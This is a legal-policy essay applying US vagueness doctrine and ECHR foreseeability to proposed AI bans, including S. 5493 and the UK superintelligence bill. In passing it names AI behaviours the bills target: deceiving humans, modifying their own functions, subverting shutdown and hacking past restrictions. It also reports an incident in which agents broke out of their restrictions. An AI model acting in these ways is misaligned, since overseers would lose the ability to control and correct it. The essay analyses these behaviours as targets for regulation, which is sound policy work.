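*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the leading case on laws that depend on a degree of risk. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a convicted felon caught with a gun faces at least 15 years in prison if he has three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. The Act lists burglary, arson, extortion and crimes with explosives as violent felonies. A further provision, known as the residual clause, adds any crime whose conduct presents a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government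 argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was for a violent felony, although a person can possess a shotgun without hurting anyone.

Judges considered how much risk the defendant's earlier type of crime carries in the "ordinary case", rather than what the defendant had actually done. They pictured a typical instance of the crime, estimated the chance that somebody would get hurt, and decided whether that chance was serious enough. They used this approach because examining the actual conduct would have meant reconstructing events from many years before, and because the Constitution generally gives juries the job of finding facts that raise a sentence.

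Judges had no agreed way to picture the ordinary case of a crime. For attempted burglary, one judge might imagine a violent struggle with a security guard, while another might imagine a neighbour who yells "Who's there?" and a burglar who runs away. The Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), which retells *Johnson*'s reasoning, repeats its sarcastic list of possible methods: a statistical analysis, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct.

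The Court tried four times between 2007 and 2011 to settle how to apply the clause, but its method kept changing, so lower courts could hardly predict the next answer. It held that attempted burglary was violent by comparing it with completed burglary, the most similar crime on the list. It held that drunk driving was not violent, however dangerous, because it was not "purposeful, violent, and aggressive". It held that failing to report to prison was not violent because none of the 160 cases in a study involved violence. Finally, it held that fleeing from the police in a car was violent, based on a mixture of statistics and common sense.

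In *Johnson*, the Court stopped trying to interpret the clause and struck it down. It found that the clause left unclear both how to measure the risk of a crime and how much risk was enough. The unclear threshold would have been acceptable alone, but the clause was void because judges had to apply that threshold to an imagined crime.

The combination is so much worse because precedents can fail to make the threshold any clearer. Suppose records showed that a certain crime injures somebody in 7% of cases, and a court held that it was violent. The next court would learn that the threshold was no higher than 7%, and after several such decisions lawyers could place it fairly closely. The attendant's rulings in Coenen's fairground example become predictable in the same way. But under the ordinary-case method, the 7% would be one judge's guess about an imagined crime, and a later judge who pictured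 the crime differently would learn almost nothing about the threshold from the earlier ruling.

Justice Alito, the only dissenter, did not think the clause's wording was to blame and would have applied it to what each defendant had actually done. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) raised the possibility that the ordinary-case method was the real problem. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), argued that the Court had to overturn its own precedent and broaden the vagueness doctrine to reach its result.

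### What *Johnson* spared

Dozens of federal and state laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk", and the government warned that a ruling for Johnson would endanger all of them. The Court answered that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply such a standard to "real-world conduct". In a reckless-driving case, for example, the standard is imprecise, but the jurors all apply it to the same event. They hear how fast the defendant drove, on what road and in what weather, and then judge how risky that was.

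This distinction decided the next two cases. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two California convictions for burglary, and the government sought to deport him for a "crime of violence". The statute defined this as a felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. In *Dimaya*, the Court found the same two uncertainties as in *Johnson* and struck down the definition by five votes to four. Burglary was hard to classify because only about 7% of burglaries involve violence, and California's offence was so broad that it could cover a dishonest door-to-door salesman.

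The government also argued that deportation is a civil matter, so a vaguer law should be good enough. Four justices rejected this because deportation is such a severe penalty. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, went further and doubted that civil laws in general should face a weaker test, since they can now take away people's homes, licences and livelihoods. His argument would help an AI developer, though no majority has adopted it. An order to destroy a model that cost a billion dollars to train is civil, but it would hurt the company more than most criminal fines.

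In *Davis*, the government tried to save a nearly identical clause by reading it differently. Maurice Davis and Andre Glover had robbed a series of petrol stations in Texas, and a federal statute added long sentences for brandishing a shotgun during a "crime of violence". The government asked the Court to stop considering the ordinary case of the crime and let the jury decide whether the robbers' actual conduct had created a substantial risk of force. The Court agreed that such a law would not be vague, and even thought that Congress might have done well to write one. But Congress had written something else, and five justices refused to expand a criminal statute to save it.

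Legislators should not rely on judges to fix a badly written trigger in an AI ban. If the statute refers to what a type of system might do, a court may decline to read it as referring to what the particular system in the case did, even if that reading would be sensible.

### More latitude for businesses

Courts apply a less strict vagueness test to laws that regulate trade. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982, text on FindLaw) concerned an Illinois village that required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside sold pipes, scales, mirrors, key chains and other goods. When its owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney told him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". Village officials seemed confused about some of the items when they testified.

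The Court upheld the ordinance anyway. Flipside had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, and the Court held that such a challenge fails unless the law is vague in all its applications, at least where no constitutional right is involved. The shop sold "roach clips", which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, and the village's guidelines plainly covered those. In *Johnson*, the Court later rejected the idea that one clear application is enough to save a vague law. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. A developer whose model had obviously broken a ban would still have trouble arguing that the ban was unclear for others.

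In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court also explained when a law may be less clear. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls this approach a set of "blunt categorizations". Courts review criminal laws, and laws that threaten constitutional rights, more strictly. They are more lenient with civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require proof of scienter, meaning a state of mind such as knowledge. A ban on AI systems could fall into both groups, since it might regulate a business, threaten its managers with prison and arguably restrict speech.

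The case for tolerating more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses is that businesses plan ahead, read the relevant law and can ask the regulator what it means. An agency can also issue rules that make a loose standard precise. This applies to the few companies that train the largest models, which employ plenty of lawyers. But a regulator can clarify the law only if it knows the answer. It can tell Flipside whether a pipe needs a licence, but it cannot tell a developer whether next year's model will have an ability that nobody has thought of.

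Even criminal law makes people bear some of the risk of guessing wrong. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), company officers charged under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, argued that they could not know which restraints of trade were "unreasonable". Justice Holmes replied that a man's fate often depends on "his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, meaning as the jury later estimates it. For example, a person whose dangerous act kills someone may be guilty of manslaughter or murder, depending on how great the danger was in common experience. *Johnson* quoted this passage with approval.

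Holmes's argument relies heavily on common experience. Jurors know roughly what happens when someone fires a gun into a crowd, but they don't know how an unfamiliar model will behave with ten times more training, and expert witnesses may be unable to tell them.

### How far knowledge can cure vagueness

Eight days before *Johnson*, the Court decided *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", stimulants that chemists had altered slightly so that they no longer matched any drug on the federal list. A 1986 law covers such products if their chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug. That phrase is no more exact than "serious potential risk". The Court read the law as requiring knowledge and said this requirement eased any concern about vagueness.

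The prosecutor can prove the knowledge by showing either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew its structure and effects, even if he didn't know they made it illegal. Someone who sold the powder believing it really was for the bath would be innocent.

A legislature could copy this approach by banning the release of a model that the developer knows is substantially similar to a named, already illegal model in its ability to write attack code. The comparison would be rough, but it would have a fixed reference point, and experts could test both models.

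A knowledge requirement helps much less when the ability is unforeseen. Nobody could commit an offence of knowingly *training* a model with such an ability, since a developer who knew about it would have foreseen it. In the earlier example of the customer-service model that can attack routers, a ban on knowingly *operating* the model after the discovery would work, but the word "unforeseen" would no longer serve a purpose, and the ban might as well name the skill.

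Recklessness looks more promising because it requires only awareness of a risk, which is less than knowledge. American criminal codes commonly define it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A recklessness requirement would have to specify which risk the developer must be aware of. Every developer knows that large models sometimes surprise the people who train them. If that general awareness is enough, every developer is reckless, and the requirement protects none of them. If the developer must have been aware of a risk of router attacks in particular, the skill was at least partly foreseen.

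A state-of-mind requirement also does little to clarify a vague term. Suppose a law forbids anyone to "knowingly release a dangerously inscrutable model". A developer may know exactly how far engineers can explain the model and still not know whether a court will call it dangerously inscrutable. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, so knowing the facts would be enough to convict. The requirement also offers little protection against arbitrary enforcement if every developer has the required state of mind and prosecutors can choose whom to charge.

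### Three ways to write the ban

The cases give different answers for three clauses that a legislature might consider.

> **Could develop:** No person may train or operate an AI system that could develop dangerous capabilities its developer did not foresee.
>
> **Named test:** No person may release an AI system that completes at least 50% of the tasks in version 3 of Test T, under the attached protocol.
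>
> **Warning signs:** No person may release an AI system in conscious disregard of a substantial risk, apparent from tests of that system, that it can break into hospital networks.

The "could develop" clause repeats both uncertainties from *Johnson*. A court would have to imagine what abilities the system might acquire, then decide how likely and how dangerous they must be for the ban to apply. The government's best reply is that the ordinary-case method ignored the defendant's actual conduct, while this clause concerns a particular model. Experts could testify about the model's size, its training data and the precautions its makers took.

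That reply has some force, and a court might accept it. But although the training run is real, as Johnson's shotgun was, it would be criminal only because of an ability the system might later have. A jury would have only competing predictions to examine, so the clause would probably be void as a criminal law.

A court might also read "could" literally, so that any chance at all is enough. The clause would then be clear, because it would cover every large model. Vagueness doctrine does not forbid broad laws, and a legislature that wants to ban all large models can say so. But if it passes a ban that everyone violates and expects prosecutors to pick out the dangerous cases, it raises the concern in *Kolender*, where the Court warned against a net "large enough to catch all possible offenders" that leaves courts to decide who belongs in it.

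The "named test" clause would almost certainly survive. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that a law is not vague merely because the incriminating fact may be hard to prove. The defect is "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". Testers may struggle to bring out a model's best performance and may argue over whether it scored 49% or 51%, but the fact in dispute is clear. The clause also gives developers timely notice because it bans release, and they can run the test before releasing a model. If it banned training instead, a developer would know the rule but not whether a training run would break it.

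Courts would not require Test T to measure danger well. For ordinary economic regulation, the Constitution requires little more than a rational connection between a rule and its purpose. The clause could therefore be valid and still ban the less dangerous of two models, as happens when exact-match and per-token scores rank them differently. A list of named traits, such as the precursor list in the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has the same protection against a vagueness challenge only if each trait comes with some way to recognise it.

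The "warning signs" clause is imprecise, but *Johnson* left laws of its type in place. Suppose successive versions of a model break into a simulated hospital network in 1%, 6% and then 20% of attempts. The security team objects in writing, but the managers cancel the remaining tests and release the model. A jury can read the results and the objection and judge what the managers did. The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also contains an offence based on recklessness, though an English court would not test it under the US vagueness doctrine.

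This clause has a different weakness. It favours companies that run no tests, because they see no warning signs. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) requires proof that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that cancelled tests after a 20% result might meet that standard, but one that had never thought of hospital networks would not. To fix this, the legislature would have to require specified tests, and even then the clause would miss an ability that appears without warning.

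### Foreseeability under the European Convention

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone for an act that was not an offence when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to require that criminal liability be foreseeable. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it held that people must be able to tell from the wording of a law, if necessary with the help of court decisions, which acts will make them liable. The Convention binds the United Kingdom and every member state of the European Union.

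The European Court of Human Rights is fairly tolerant of imprecise wording, especially when a law applies to professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager for selling products such as aspirin and vitamin C, because only pharmacists could sell a "medicinal product". The definition left borderline cases unclear. The Court still found no violation, since the manager could have taken legal advice, and people who run a business should take special care in assessing its risks. Judges may also clarify an offence gradually, as long as the result stays close to the essence of the offence and defendants could reasonably have foreseen it.

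An AI company would therefore get little sympathy for failing to consult a lawyer. But while a lawyer could have told Cantoni how French courts had treated vitamin C, no lawyer could say which unforeseen abilities a model "could develop", so that clause is vulnerable under Article 7 for much the same reason as in the United States. The other two clauses would probably pass.

The European Court of Human Rights has also protected businesses that could not have known they were breaking the law. In *Sud Fondi v. Italy* (2009), Italian courts acquitted the builders of a coastal development in Bari because the planning rules were so obscure that their mistake was excusable, but still ordered the confiscation of the land and buildings. The Court held that the confiscation violated Article 7, although Italian law did not class it as a criminal penalty. By analogy, a state that seized a model under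 an incomprehensible ban would risk violating Article 7 even if it called the seizure administrative. A developer who understands a ban but does not foresee what the model can do has a weaker claim, because the builders' mistake was about the law.

### If building a model is speech

A US court would apply a stricter vagueness test if it thought that an AI ban restricted speech. *Hoffman Estates*, quoting an earlier case, explains that people who cannot tell where a restriction begins "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", so they avoid some lawful speech too. A challenger would then not have to show that the statute was vague in every application.

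Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on the litigation over Snuffle, an encryption program by Daniel Bernstein. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so Bernstein needed a licence to publish his. A district court held that his source code was speech. The appeals court also ruled for Bernstein on source code and expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs, though Mark and Scher read it as denying that object code is speech. The court later withdrew its decision to rehear the case but never issued a new ruling, so the case is not binding precedent.

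The argument about weights is still plausible, because programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. However, a different appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that even object code can be speech, though it allowed more regulation because code also makes computers do things. Weights could receive the same partial protection.

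The form of the ban would then matter as much as its wording. A prior restraint stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order classifying AI research, from an administrative one, such as a licence to release a model. Courts presume that the classic form is unconstitutional, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify it. Even if models are speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme with proper procedural safeguards.

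Safeguards alone would not make a vague licensing test constitutional. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), which concerned permits for marches, the Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for officials who license speech. A rule that let a regulator refuse a licence because a model "could develop" unforeseen abilities would not meet that requirement, but a rule that made the regulator grant the licence whenever the model scored below 50% on Test T probably would.

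### xAI's suit against California

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California AI law, Assembly Bill 2013, as unconstitutionally vague. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and also claimed that the law compelled speech and took its property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that xAI repeated the vagueness argument in January when it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the lawsuit.

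Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court similarly wanted to look at the challenger's own conduct before considering hypothetical cases. To win such a suit, a developer should probably explain which entries in its own summary it cannot write, and why.

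The ruling left open whether the law is valid. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An injunction, however, requires that a win be likely. AI Law Wiki overstates the decision by describing it as upholding the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* correctly stresses that the judge was not approving the law's constitutionality. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

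The case only weakly supports vague AI bans. "High-level summary" is a matter of degree, but a developer unsure how much to disclose can publish a longer summary. If it is unsure whether its model might acquire a forbidden ability, its only comparable precaution is not to train the model.

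## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

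A developer can tell whether the pause applies by counting operations, but the permanent ban has no numerical threshold. It covers superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", so someone has to find out what a system can do to tell whether the ban applies.

### What counts as superintelligence

Three weeks before the bill was introduced, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, whose definition included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. News reports describe a narrower definition in the introduced bill. Stan reports that it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026) likewise reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial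 superintelligence* that the system must exceed human ability.

The choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether a product already on sale is illegal. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the sponsors' summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence means AI that surpasses it. If Brockman was right, a ban on AI that matches humans would cover Astra, but a ban on AI that exceeds them might not.

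Both versions also leave open which humans to use for the comparison. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 90 of 100 tasks and the best specialist on 40. It exceeds human performance on most tasks only if the comparison is with the average adult.

The words "can easily be modified" would close a loophole, since a company could otherwise block an ability with a filter and remove the filter later. But they would also make the law depend on versions of the system that nobody has built. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a small model that would otherwise appear only in larger ones. Fine-tuning that is easy for a company with thousands of spare chips may be impossible for a hospital, so an official would have to decide whose effort counts and how much effort is still "easy".

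The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Testers cannot safely observe that ability in full, so the evidence would have to come from simulations. Experts would disagree about how closely those simulations resemble the real world.

### The precursor traits

Because superintelligence is hard to identify in time, the precursor ban would probably matter more in practice. Del Schlangen examined its wording in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

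Both reckless and intentional violations carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

"Could lead to" raises the same problem as the "could develop" clause discussed under *Johnson*, because a court would have to imagine a future system. Almost any advance in AI, even a better memory chip, could lead to superintelligence. The phrase's effect therefore depends on whether the list of six traits is complete. If it is, developers know which traits to look for, and "could lead to" only explains why Congress chose them. If the six are just examples, a prosecutor could propose a seventh after a company had trained its model.

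Schlangen's article identifies two of the six: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), named as a dangerous ability the bill would ban.

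The table suggests who could measure each trait and whether models already on the market would have it.

| Trait | Who could measure it, and how | Do released models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | An evaluator with access to company records compares progress with and without AI help | The sponsors think so, but it depends on "greatly" |
| Hacking into computers | Security testers set the model loose on a copy of a real network | The sponsors think so |
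| Uplift in weapons design | Government scientists compare people working with and without the model | Probably, if any help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Researchers count how many people believe the model's false statements | Yes, at least on request |
| Modifying its own functions | Engineers check whether the system can change its instructions, code or weights | It depends on the access the operator gives it |
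| Subverting shutdown (probable) | Testers order a shutdown in a simulation and count how often the model interferes | It depends on the scenario and the failure rate that counts |

To assess hacking ability, a court might use a developer's own scale, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose highest rating for dangerous abilities is "critical". Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities in one of its systems. But a prosecutor under S. 5493 would have to prove that the system *displays* the trait, and a developer's failure to rule it out is much weaker evidence. A system could therefore worry its developer and still fall outside the ban. The bill's wording might be easier to satisfy than OpenAI's "critical" rating, since breaking into one badly protected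 computer is also hacking.

A definition of "uplift" must specify both a baseline and an amount. Suppose 100 volunteers try a harmless exercise that resembles one step of weapons design, and 10 succeed using a search engine. Another 100 use both a search engine and the model, and 14 succeed. With groups this small, a difference of four could easily be luck, so a second laboratory might find no uplift. Even if the difference were real, Congress would have to decide whether four extra successes in a hundred justify a ban when a good chemistry textbook might help as much.

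The deception trait is defined by capability rather than propensity. A model that can play a convincing liar in a detective story or bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, but the sponsors are presumably worried about models that deceive people without being asked. A developer could almost completely train away that tendency and still have a system with the banned capacity.

Self-modification looks easier to check, because engineers can inspect a system's permissions. But two companies might run identical weights, with only the first letting its copy rewrite its own instructions. The second company can comply by refusing that permission if the trait means what a system can do as installed, but both companies have broken the law if it means what the weights could do with permission.

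### METR's evidence on AI research

The research trait has the best evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. According to Reason, METR estimated that progress by Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

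The bill bans any system with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. To compare METR's estimate with that standard, we can set the earlier rate of progress at 1 and the new rate at 2. If AI use caused more than half of the increase, and the causes add up, the rate without the extra AI help would have been below 1.5. The extra help therefore multiplied progress by at least 2/1.5, or about 1.33. If the extra help caused the whole increase, it multiplied progress by 2.

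| Share of the increase due to AI | Rate without the extra AI help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.33 times |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 1 | 2 times |

One judge might call a speed-up of a third "great", while another might require a doubling. Replacing "greatly" with a number would settle what the law means but not this case, because Anthropic could fall on either side of a threshold of 1.5 times, depending on the share.

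Engineers were already using AI to write code in 2024, so using that year as the baseline also leaves out whatever help they had then. Research also includes choosing the question and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, so a model could greatly speed up well-specified tasks while researchers spent just as long on this other work.

METR's finding also doesn't match the bill because METR estimated how fast a company's models were improving, while the bill bans a *system* with a certain capacity. Anthropic's progress also depended on its staff, its chips and its earlier models. The same model might accelerate research at a company with 100,000 chips and make almost no difference at one with 100, where researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. A prosecutor would have to say which model had the capacity, and whether it kept that capacity when someone else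 used it.

Schlangen thinks the word "automate" avoids the argument over "greatly", and there is some support for his reading. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, reports that AI has written 80% of the codebase for Anthropic's Claude. If automating research means automating any substantial part of it, Claude seems to qualify.

However, courts usually try to avoid reading a statute in a way that makes any phrase redundant. If automating one part of research were enough, Congress would have had little need to add "greatly accelerate". A defence lawyer could therefore argue that "automate" means taking over the whole process, and that partial help counts only if the acceleration is great. The case would then depend again on the meaning of "greatly". The argument is reasonable, but a company would be unwise to rely on it when its managers could go to prison.

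METR's assessment would still matter for proving a defendant's state of mind. Managers who have read such a report can hardly deny knowing of the risk that their models accelerate research, and a jury could find them reckless if they continue. A rival with equally capable models and no outside evaluator would be harder to convict. METR's report also came after the acceleration had begun, so a developer could not have relied on it when deciding whether to train the models.

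### Would the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have, going by the sponsors' own description. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions closely match the listed traits.

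A court would not convict a developer because of a press release, since it is not a test result, but the objection exposes a tension in the bill's structure. Under the pause, companies stop work on advanced systems, wait for rules and then apply for charters. If every advanced system has a precursor trait, the permanent ban already covers it, leaving little to charter. Some large models might fall outside the ban, such as one trained only on protein structures. Casar may have had such systems in mind when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". A court could read the traits narrowly to leave the charter scheme some purpose, but the text would give it little guidance on how narrowly.

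The sponsors could accept the objection and answer that today's systems are already too dangerous. Sanders compared AI companies to drivers "racing towards a cliff", who ought to brake rather than ease off the accelerator. In the September announcement, he and Casar cited a July incident in which, by their account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions. If developers can take that long to notice a loss of control, a law that applies only after serious harm may come too late.

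Some scientists share their concern about automated research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. If that happened quickly, regulators might have only months after the first clear sign before they faced a system they could not control.

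The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its systems went beyond its ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic and Meta had made similar commitments. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. That is a good argument for a binding law, but it does not show that these traits are the right triggers. The companies promised to stop when their safeguards were inadequate, while S. 5493 would apply even to a system with excellent safeguards.

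The case for acting before harm is sound, but the trait must still distinguish systems likely to lead to disaster from the rest. If nearly every advanced model has at least one listed trait, the list does little to distinguish them. Congress could get much the same result from the compute threshold alone, with far less uncertainty for everyone bound by it. Some people who share the sponsors' fears also want a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

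### Precise precursors

A lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 had urged legislators to ban precursors, but to define them much more precisely. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals to ban whatever AI "could lead to human extinction". A law that applies only after the outcome cannot work, because extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The post recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for developing certain abilities above defined thresholds. Its illustrative examples include autonomous replication and systematic deception.

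The argument is slightly inaccurate about what it criticizes. A ban on systems that *could* lead to extinction can apply before anyone dies, because "could" requires only a prediction. That prediction is hard to prove, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence in S. 5493 has the same problem. The lawyer advised naming abilities and setting thresholds for them, but the bill only names them.

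The post takes its model from nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. These clear thresholds mostly start scrutiny rather than a ban. International inspectors aim to detect whether a state has diverted those amounts of plutonium or uranium, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement. Researchers also have no unit for deception comparable to a mass of plutonium, which anyone with the right instruments can weigh and which physics links to a bomb.

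Strict liability would remove the argument about what managers knew and the advantage of avoiding tests. The post cites US export controls, under which a company can break the law by unintentionally supplying restricted software. An unintentional violation can bring civil fines, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful one. Courts would scrutinise strict liability much more closely if it carried 20 years in prison.

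The lawyer also fears that, without good definitions, politicians will set compute limits and companies will find ways around them. That could happen, but companies could also get around capability thresholds. If the threshold is a 50% score on a replication test, a developer can train the model to score 49%.

### Testing before a ban

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit to tests first. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, which Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-summary site CongressDocket, which cites the bill's definitions. That is ten times the threshold in S. 5493, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the Sanders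 pause but outside Hawley's programme.

Under S. 2938, nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without complying with the programme, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the programme's methods, including classified tests, third-party assessments and attacks at least as strong as real attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Quiver Quantitative, the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results. The plan would include monitoring emergent capabilities.

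Emergent capability is a vague concept, but it is much easier to use as a reason for testing than for a ban, since a false alarm wastes only some testing time. Deployment is illegal based on the amount of compute and the failure to comply, and both are fairly easy to prove. However, the company only has to take part in the testing, so it could get alarming results and still release its model unless Congress or the department found another power to stop it.

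S. 2938 would probably also miss much of what METR measured, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research for months without selling it. S. 5493 expressly covers this internal use. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on December 4, 2026, seems to do the same. It would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems "are used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

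Tying a ban to a test lets an identifiable tester make the decision and produces a record that a court can review. If the ban on a particular system began only after the tester reported, it could also spare developers from guessing whether they have committed a crime. But the tester would still need to know which result puts a system among the most dangerous. And because the test comes after training, a thief could steal the weights during the test.

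None of these proposals is law. S. 2938 was still in committee in June 2026. Cappelletti gave S. 5493 "long odds" when its sponsors introduced it. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Casar also wants a smaller bill to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its assessment. In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject was "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

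A skinny bill with the same research trait would therefore raise the same dispute over "automate" and "greatly". Casar could avoid it by banning an act by the developer, such as letting an AI system start training its successor before a named employee has approved the design. A jury could determine whether and when the employee approved it. Such a rule would be easy to apply, but a company could satisfy it by having the employee approve designs without reading them.

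## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sanders and Casar named dangerous abilities but did not specify how much of each is too much. The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was an attempt to fill that gap with a test for when an ability has grown enough to matter. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill.

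According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group wrote the text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI published the draft the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill Sobel introduced. That definition differs by one word from the one in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with "capability" instead of "capabilities", and a court would hardly read the two versions differently. The draft's other 41 clauses could still differ from those in the introduced bill.

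### What the draft covers and what it bans

Clause 2 of the draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The bill therefore covers systems that are unpredictable in this sense, but its bans are set out in other clauses. A spam filter that learns from the messages its user deletes is an AI system under clause 2, yet its owner can still use it. The definition can be this loose because meeting it has no severe consequences.

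The wording also avoids the main problem with "unforeseen". A developer may correctly predict that its next model will translate Welsh but never specify how, so the law would still cover the model despite the accurate prediction.

Clause 3 defines superintelligence by its effects. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike under the US bill, a court would not have to decide which humans the system must outperform. But it would have to judge a capability that evaluators cannot test directly, because they cannot have a model attack the real army.

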